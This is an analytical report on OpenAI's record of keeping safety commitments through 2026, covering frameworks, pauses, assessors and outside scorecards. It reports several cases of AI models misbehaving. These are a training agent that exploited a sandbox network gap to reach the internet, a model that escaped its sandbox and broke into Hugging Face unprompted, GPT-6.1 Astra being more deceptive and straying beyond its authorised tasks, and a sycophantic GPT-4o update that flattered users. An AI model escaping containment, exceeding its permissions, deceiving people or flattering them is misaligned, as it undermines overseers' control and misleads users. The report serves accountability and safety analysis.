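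It is fairer to judge OpenAI by what it did once it had reason to suspect the rating, since it could not respond to a test result before it had one. By that standard it did well. Without waiting for proof, it announced its suspicion within a day and stopped the work that did not meet its new requirements. On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, it reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused.

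OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and the framework did not clearly require it to. The rule calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI listed stricter controls on 7 August and let work that met them continue. But it had not written down beforehand what a Critical standard involved, and it had not finished the framework update that it had expected to complete before it had a Critical model. OpenAI was therefore deciding which safeguards would be sufficient while under pressure to finish the model they applied to.

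An outside study, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood up to 21 July, about two weeks before the Astra finding.

### The September incident

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an AI agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the sandbox's network controls and used it to reach the public internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timing from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and employees had to shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

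OpenAI had published its targets for such cases a month earlier. The alert arrived well within the 30-minute target. For the most serious alerts, staff should also pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alarm within another 30 minutes, but this run continued for about two hours past that deadline. An escape to the internet ought to be classed as one of the most serious alerts, and if this one was, OpenAI missed its own standard.

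The incident is also the best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards during development were inadequate after the Critical rating. OpenAI had restarted large-scale training because it believed the new controls were good enough, but both the network isolation and the automatic stop then failed. The consequences seem to have been small. However, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI could not have known that the agent would only try to consult a chatbot.

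OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would never resume training the model involved, and it published its incident report within five days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it.

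It is hard to say how far this pause was voluntary, because OpenAI would have found it very awkward to carry on. The Critical rule would have required it to stop if the model was as capable as Astra and its safeguards had proved insufficient. Politicians were also demanding more control. Two members of Congress had proposed a law after the Hugging Face breach that would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, and California's governor had signed an order promoting "kill switches" two days before the September incident.

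OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. According to its *Control Room*, the system tracks every research workload that runs a model and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also supposed to stop models if it breaks down, which would address the failed automatic stop of 20 September. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act, so the system cannot help if staff take two hours to decide.

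### GPT-6.1 Astra and the move to safety cases

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

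This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety reasons before it could hurt anyone. Except for the restrictions on Astra, every earlier pause had followed an incident. OpenAI lost a launch, but customers waited only weeks for a newer model, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

This is harder to call a kept promise. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and poor alignment in a model that can attack hardened systems could raise that risk. But Jain referred to the company's alignment standards, and OpenAI had not published a score that a model must reach. On 18 August it had written only that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, so outsiders could not have pointed to a missed score if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra.

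On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI set out how it wanted to make such decisions in future. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

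Safety cases go beyond the 2025 framework, which requires reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards but ties those reports to thresholds and releases. With safety cases, a team would also have to show that a training run is safe enough to continue, rather than wait for a test to show that it is dangerous. Nobody could yet hold OpenAI to this, since it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

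By 18 November OpenAI had gone further, requiring one review before its own staff could use a research model and another before its public release. It relies mainly on containment during research and on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, then adds protection against misuse after release. OpenAI said the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These reviews could have caught the long-running model's behaviour before staff used it, but only with better tests, because the model had passed the ones OpenAI had at the time. The rules are new, so most of the evidence on whether OpenAI follows them will come from its next few models.

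### Assessors inside the company

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from OpenAI or from journalists' sources. Outside testers had usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-level access.

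On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. The principles included giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

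On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned and under control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
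| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers at OpenAI who use Goodfire's own tools to analyse models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests |

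This is much closer access than outside testers had to o1 or ChatGPT Agent. METR can choose its own priorities within the run it is studying. Transluce will see OpenAI's safety case documents, so it may be able to confirm whether OpenAI writes them.

The programme is still not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment,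 the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's statement. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access. OpenAI could still keep the promise then, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

The publication terms are better than those OpenAI's private testers accepted earlier. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the participating staff. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can then state publicly whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and OpenAI's responses. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company.

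Apollo Research will publish two reports on similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

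Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may be valuable for safety, but it is less useful as an independent check.

The most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. The long-running model that escaped its sandbox and the agent that reached the internet in September were both internal at the time. If Transluce finds a similar problem in a model that OpenAI never releases, it can tell the board's committee but not the public.

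None of the four had published findings from the programme by early December. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will probably end in March.

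## Promises OpenAI broke or weakened in the same years

Some complaints about OpenAI's record concern practices described above, such as late or missing system cards, shorter testing and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The others concern computing power for safety research, the terms on which staff left, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and changes to the Preparedness Framework and the people who apply it.

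Judging a promise broken or weakened requires the same standard of proof as judging it kept. A promise is clearly broken only if OpenAI published it beforehand and public evidence establishes the breach. A rule is "lawfully revised" if OpenAI had said it might replace the rule and then did so openly before acting under the new version.

| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Clearly broken | OpenAI admitted that the model behaved in a way its published guidelines discouraged. |
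| Computing power for the Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024 | Disputed | The team reportedly got far less than 20%, but OpenAI says the pledge covered the whole company. |
| Preparedness team, July 2026 | Disputed | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies. |
| Persuasion and the clause on rivals, April 2025 | Lawfully revised | OpenAI announced and explained both changes. |
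| Testing of fine-tuned models, April 2025 | Revised, perhaps without the promised explanation | A former employee said OpenAI had reduced this commitment "quietly". |
| Exit agreements, until May 2024 | Admitted fault, but no specific promise broken | OpenAI had not promised to let former staff criticise it. |

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It set a goal of four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that existing training methods rely on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise a model far more capable than they were. The team planned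 to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of computing power to expand its work.

OpenAI based the pledge on the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. It might mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold by the final year, the first reading would give the effort 2% of the new total and the second 0.5%.

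Six people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

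Leike supported part of this account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, when about 25 members remained. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In July 2024 US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to keep the pledge. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV's report on the letter, that the promise covered "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much OpenAI had provided.

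The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. It describes the team as the company's main research bet but says OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". It also allows four years, so OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide the full amount. But it reserves the computing power for the problem of superintelligence, and describes the team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI is counting that existing work towards the 20%, it has replaced its pledge with an easier one.

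The reports that the team was short of compute are convincing, partly because OpenAI responded by disputing what the pledge covered. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as written, because that would require figures for how much compute it has used for superintelligence alignment since 2023.

### Exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) called this threat unusual even for Silicon Valley. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the equity could be worth millions of dollars.

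The agreements made all of OpenAI's other promises harder to check, because employees are often the only people who know whether the company keeps them. Some of Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity. Senator Grassley wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

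Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also said he had not known about the provision and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on this explanation. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. Altman may not have read the clause, but Business Insider reported that it had been standard since 2019 and that Kwon had signed separation agreements containing it. Kwon apologised to staff and said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign.

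OpenAI withdrew the terms that month. It told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork. In its reply to the senators, it promised not to enforce existing clauses unless the company and the employee had each agreed not to disparage the other.

The senators had also asked about other ways to penalise critics, such as excluding them from tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. OpenAI repeated only that it would not cancel equity, which did not rule out the other penalties. Former employees who cannot sell their shares may be almost as afraid to speak out as those who could lose them.

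The agreements conflicted with OpenAI's stated values, as IT Brew noted, but those values were too general to test, so the agreements do not strictly count as a broken promise. The promise to stop enforcing them was specific, and the available evidence weakly suggests that OpenAI has kept it. Former employees, including the safety researcher Steven Adler, who objected to the 2025 framework, have since criticised OpenAI under their own names.

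### The GPT-4o update

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour, discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

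The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some answers more likely and others less. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

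The update did well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it, so it had to weigh the good results against a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

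Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trial over the testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since testers often have vague doubts about models that turn out to be harmless. But OpenAI's guidelines covered this behaviour, so the company should have had a way to measure it.

OpenAI responded quickly once it recognised the problem, changing the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. By then the update had been widely available for several days in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

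This is the clearest breach because OpenAI confirmed both the standard and its failure to meet it. The breach is still limited, because the Model Spec describes OpenAI's aims and no published rule required the company to stop a launch over sycophancy. The tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

On 2 May OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the other results looked good. Its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model was more deceptive, is consistent with this promise.

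### What OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion, saying it did not meet the five criteria for the risks the company would track most closely. Such a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead rely on the Model Spec, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

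In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's changed approach to persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended OpenAI, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

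In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected more fundamentally that people who have been manipulated may not want anyone to undo it, so the harm could be irreversible even if it happens slowly. The 2023 framework rated a model critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Terms of service would offer little protection against such a model. OpenAI had not reported one that came close, but that is a reason to keep measuring persuasion with little effort rather than stop measuring it.

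The sycophantic update also showed a weakness in OpenAI's alternative. OpenAI released the update ten days after saying the Model Spec would help deal with persuasion. The updated model encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI had no launch test to catch this.

OpenAI also began tracking two kinds of autonomy less closely: a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and its ability to copy itself and resist being shut down. OpenAI moved both to its list of research topics because it thought it did not yet understand the threats well enough. Mowshowitz objected at the time that autonomy was advancing too quickly for this. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to, which was the kind of danger he had identified, though closer tracking might not have prevented it.

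### The clause on rivals and the testing of fine-tuned models

The new framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

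OpenAI's argument depends on marginal risk, the extra danger its release would add. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may protect very few people. OpenAI also attached the conditions described earlier, including that its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

That condition would prevent an endless race to the bottom if every company adopted and obeyed the same clause. OpenAI could lower its safeguards towards those of a careless rival, but the rival could not then cite OpenAI to lower its own further, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI judges most of the conditions itself. Outsiders could easily check only whether it had publicly acknowledged the change.

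In 2023 OpenAI promised to fine-tune its models for dangerous tasks and test the results, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, which can make it better at a particular task. Adler said the 2025 version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He still welcomed the update as a whole and noted that OpenAI had not strictly been required to make it.

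If Adler is right, the change could hide dangers. A helpful-only model will answer dangerous questions, but nobody has trained it to be especially good at them. Someone who stole the model could do that training, so tests on the helpful-only version alone may underestimate the harm. OpenAI still promises to "measure the full extent of model capabilities", which could include fine-tuning, but the company can choose the method.

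### When revising a rule is little better than breaking it

OpenAI labelled its first framework a beta version and called it "a living document", so nobody could reasonably have expected it to stay the same. Allowing revisions makes sense because companies learn from testing, and a company that could never correct its safety rules would either follow bad ones or refuse to publish any. People also get notice when a company revises its rules openly. From April 2025, anyone concerned about persuasion could read that OpenAI would no longer test for it under the framework, and could object or do the testing themselves. When a company secretly breaks a rule, people get no such notice, and its other published rules become less believable.

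The difference between breaking a promise and weakening it matters much less if a company rewrites a rule just before it would have to follow it. If OpenAI had deleted the biology safeguards from its framework on 16 July 2025, the day before it released ChatGPT Agent, it would have broken no rule, but the public would have lost the same protection as if it had. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

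There is little evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for this reason. The highest rating on OpenAI's published scorecards for GPT-4o and o1 was medium, which did not prevent a release. Removing the category after a result just below high would have been far more suspicious.

A revision that the company does not clearly disclose is also little better than a breach. In Seoul in 2024, OpenAI promised to explain changes in its approach publicly. It did so for persuasion and for the clause on rivals. But Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the framework's list of changes because it was incomplete, and Adler objected partly because OpenAI had acted quietly. OpenAI was entitled to narrow its rule on testing fine-tuned models, but if it did so without explaining why, it may have broken its Seoul promise.

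### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the breach at Hugging Face, and divided the team's work among existing teams. The Preparedness team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to prevent it. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between safety, security, research and model development.

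OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had slowed some of its training for safety reasons (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web updated its article.

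OpenAI and the Financial Times agree about much of what happened. Both describe specialists in charge of separate subjects. The Financial Times placed them within existing teams, and OpenAI did not deny this. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI and the newspaper disagree mainly about whether the remaining arrangement still amounts to a team.

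OpenAI's history makes the newspaper's description more plausible. Besides the Superalignment team, it had dissolved a team that studied readiness for highly capable AI and, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, a seven-person group that promoted the company's mission. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that the company merged safety with research in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a series of departures from the safety and alignment teams, including the head of ethics, who had held the job for less than a year.

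The reorganisation could still be an improvement, because developers can ignore warnings from a separate safety team more easily than objections from colleagues who work on the same model. But specialists who each watch one subject may miss a danger that combines several. The Hugging Face breach involved hacking skill, unusual persistence and gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, so somebody needs to assess such risks together. Jain may now have that job, but OpenAI has not explained publicly how she and the Safety Advisory Group divide it.

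Even if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI did not necessarily break its framework, which assigns the Safety Advisory Group to oversee the rules. The work also continued after July, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

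## How outsiders have scored the record, and whether kept promises offset broken ones

A single verdict on OpenAI requires weighing the promises it kept against those it broke. In published assessments, a group of academics ranked OpenAI first among 16 companies, a non-profit's expert panel gave it a C, and a group of critics said it had met the minimum but not the intent. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

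### The White House pledges

In August 2025 Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published the first comprehensive study of whether companies had acted on their pledges to the White House. Sixteen companies had signed the pledges, the last of them Apple in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or restricts access to model weights. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They judged each company on its flagship model, so the argument that the pledges did not cover a model such as GPT-4o did not raise OpenAI's score.

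Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so the rate is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google scored 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%. OpenAI missed the points for having a programme to detect insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting the uses the model is suited to, empowering trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand the technology. No company got the point for helping citizens. The two missed points for public reporting are more surprising, because OpenAI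 had been publishing system cards and at least eleven other companies got the point for reporting limitations.

A missed point means only that the scorers did not find enough public evidence. OpenAI may have had a programme against insider threats in 2024 and not disclosed it for security reasons. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent mentioned teams that look for disloyal employees.

The points OpenAI earned need similar caution. The scorers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when the company had also acted against the pledge. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under the same rules, the reported shortage of computing power for the Superalignment team could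 not affect OpenAI's point for advancing safety research. OpenAI also got the point for sharing information with the government because it had signed the memorandum with the US institute. That signature is weaker evidence of sharing than the institute's own report on o1.

The study acknowledges that companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". It therefore measures disclosure well but conduct poorly, and OpenAI's 83.3% score is not the rate at which the company keeps its promises.

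The percentage also depends on how much each indicator counts. If every missed indicator counts *w* times as much as an earned one, OpenAI's score is:

25 ÷ (25 + 5*w*)

The score is 83.3% if kept and missed indicators count equally, 62.5% if each missed indicator counts three times, and 50% if each counts five times. There is no correct weight, because the choice depends on how much more the reader thinks a broken promise matters than a kept one.

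Penalising every miss more heavily lowers all the scores without changing the companies' order, but giving some subjects more weight than others can change it. The eighth commitment, for instance, covers research on problems such as climate change, training for students and workers, and public understanding of AI, most of which has little to do with safety. If that commitment's three indicators were excluded, Anthropic would come first with 24 out of 27 (88.9%), ahead of OpenAI with 23 (85.2%).

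OpenAI's large lead over the average company is more robust. Four indicators cover ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, and companies that produce neither automatically got full credit for them. Without those four, OpenAI would score 80.8% and the average would fall to about 47%.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July, covers more of what companies do. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had criticised OpenAI's clause on rivals, but the institute left the grading to seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that OpenAI answered. The experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best. They used absolute standards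 instead of ranking the companies, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domains.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | C | B | C- |
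| Information sharing | B- | B+ | B- |
| Overall | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) |

OpenAI came second overall. Its grade fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition, but its new score was only 0.02 short of a C+, so the drop means little. The institute put OpenAI slightly ahead of the others in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. In existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company did better than a D+.

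The institute also found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer cited OpenAI's clause on rivals as an example. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the main finding and as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

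OpenAI's C grade and its 83.3% score are compatible. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of taking a promised step, while the panel graded the quality of its safety practices, promised or not. A company can earn the point for publishing a safety framework and still get a mediocre grade for its contents.

The index has limits too. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and some indicators reflect the institute's own views, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grade does not reflect the Hugging Face breach, the restrictions on Astra or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A panel that considered all three might have raised or lowered the grade.

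### The agreement with California's attorney general

OpenAI also made promises to California in exchange for permission to restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, let OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must legally consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The next day, Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized".

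Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a coalition that monitors the agreement, counts 20 concessions across California's memorandum and a parallel statement from Delaware's attorney general. The coalition thinks the most important is the requirement that the new company's directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone.

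In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They were probably EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits, because the *Report Card* mentions a letter the critics sent Bonta in May, and a press release from the Economic Security Project announced a letter to him from that coalition. According to KPBS (2025), the coalition had argued for more than a year that OpenAI should have to transfer its assets to an independent non-profit, so its members opposed the restructuring from the start. The *Report Card* gives a short verdict on each subject, supported by links to news stories, court papers and OpenAI's announcements. It has no numerical scale or outside panel.

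They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline. Nine of its 11 directors still sat on both boards, so it is hard to see how the Foundation could act independently of the company it controls.

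The critics are right about the conflict of interest, but OpenAI did what it had agreed to do, and early. If Bonta wanted a board with a majority of independent directors, the agreement should have required one. The appointment counts as a demonstrably kept promise because the requirement was public and had a deadline, and anyone can check who sits on the two boards. But it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI keeps voluntary promises, since it made this one to a law enforcement official whose objection could have blocked its plans.

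The authors judged OpenAI more harshly on AI safety, writing that it had removed safety from its mission and had since dismantled safety teams. The second charge rests on doubtful facts. The authors first wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams after the restructuring, but then said the closures took place over about two years, and the Superalignment team closed in May 2024, 17 months before the agreement. They also wrote that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face breach. The Financial Times reported that this happened shortly after the breach, and OpenAI denies that it happened.

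A more relevant complaint concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and resource properly. The committee exists, but in November 2025 Not For Private Gain doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do its work. The word "properly" is vague enough that both sides can claim to be right.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Bonta sued under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the 2025 agreement, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that Bonta appeared to be singling out the company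 for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Whether the kept promises offset the broken ones

Offsetting could mean that the good done by the kept promises makes up for the harm done by the broken ones, but nobody has the figures to test that. The more useful claim is that OpenAI has kept enough of its promises for people to trust it to keep the rest. This argument depends on four assumptions.

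One problem with offsetting broken promises against kept ones is that most promises aren't interchangeable, because they protect different people. Publishing the o1 scorecard didn't help employees whose exit agreements forbade them to criticise the company, nor did giving UK AISI early access to ChatGPT Agent help Hugging Face.

The AI Safety Index's overall grade is an average, so OpenAI's B- for information sharing partly makes up for its D+ for existential safety. Someone who thinks a single serious weakness is enough to cause a disaster might use the lowest grade instead, which would give both OpenAI and Anthropic a D+.

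It makes more sense to let a kept promise offset a broken one when both serve the same purpose. For example, tests by METR and the government institutes provided some of the outside scrutiny that the audits promised in 2023 would have given. OpenAI's record on access therefore partly makes up for its record on audits.

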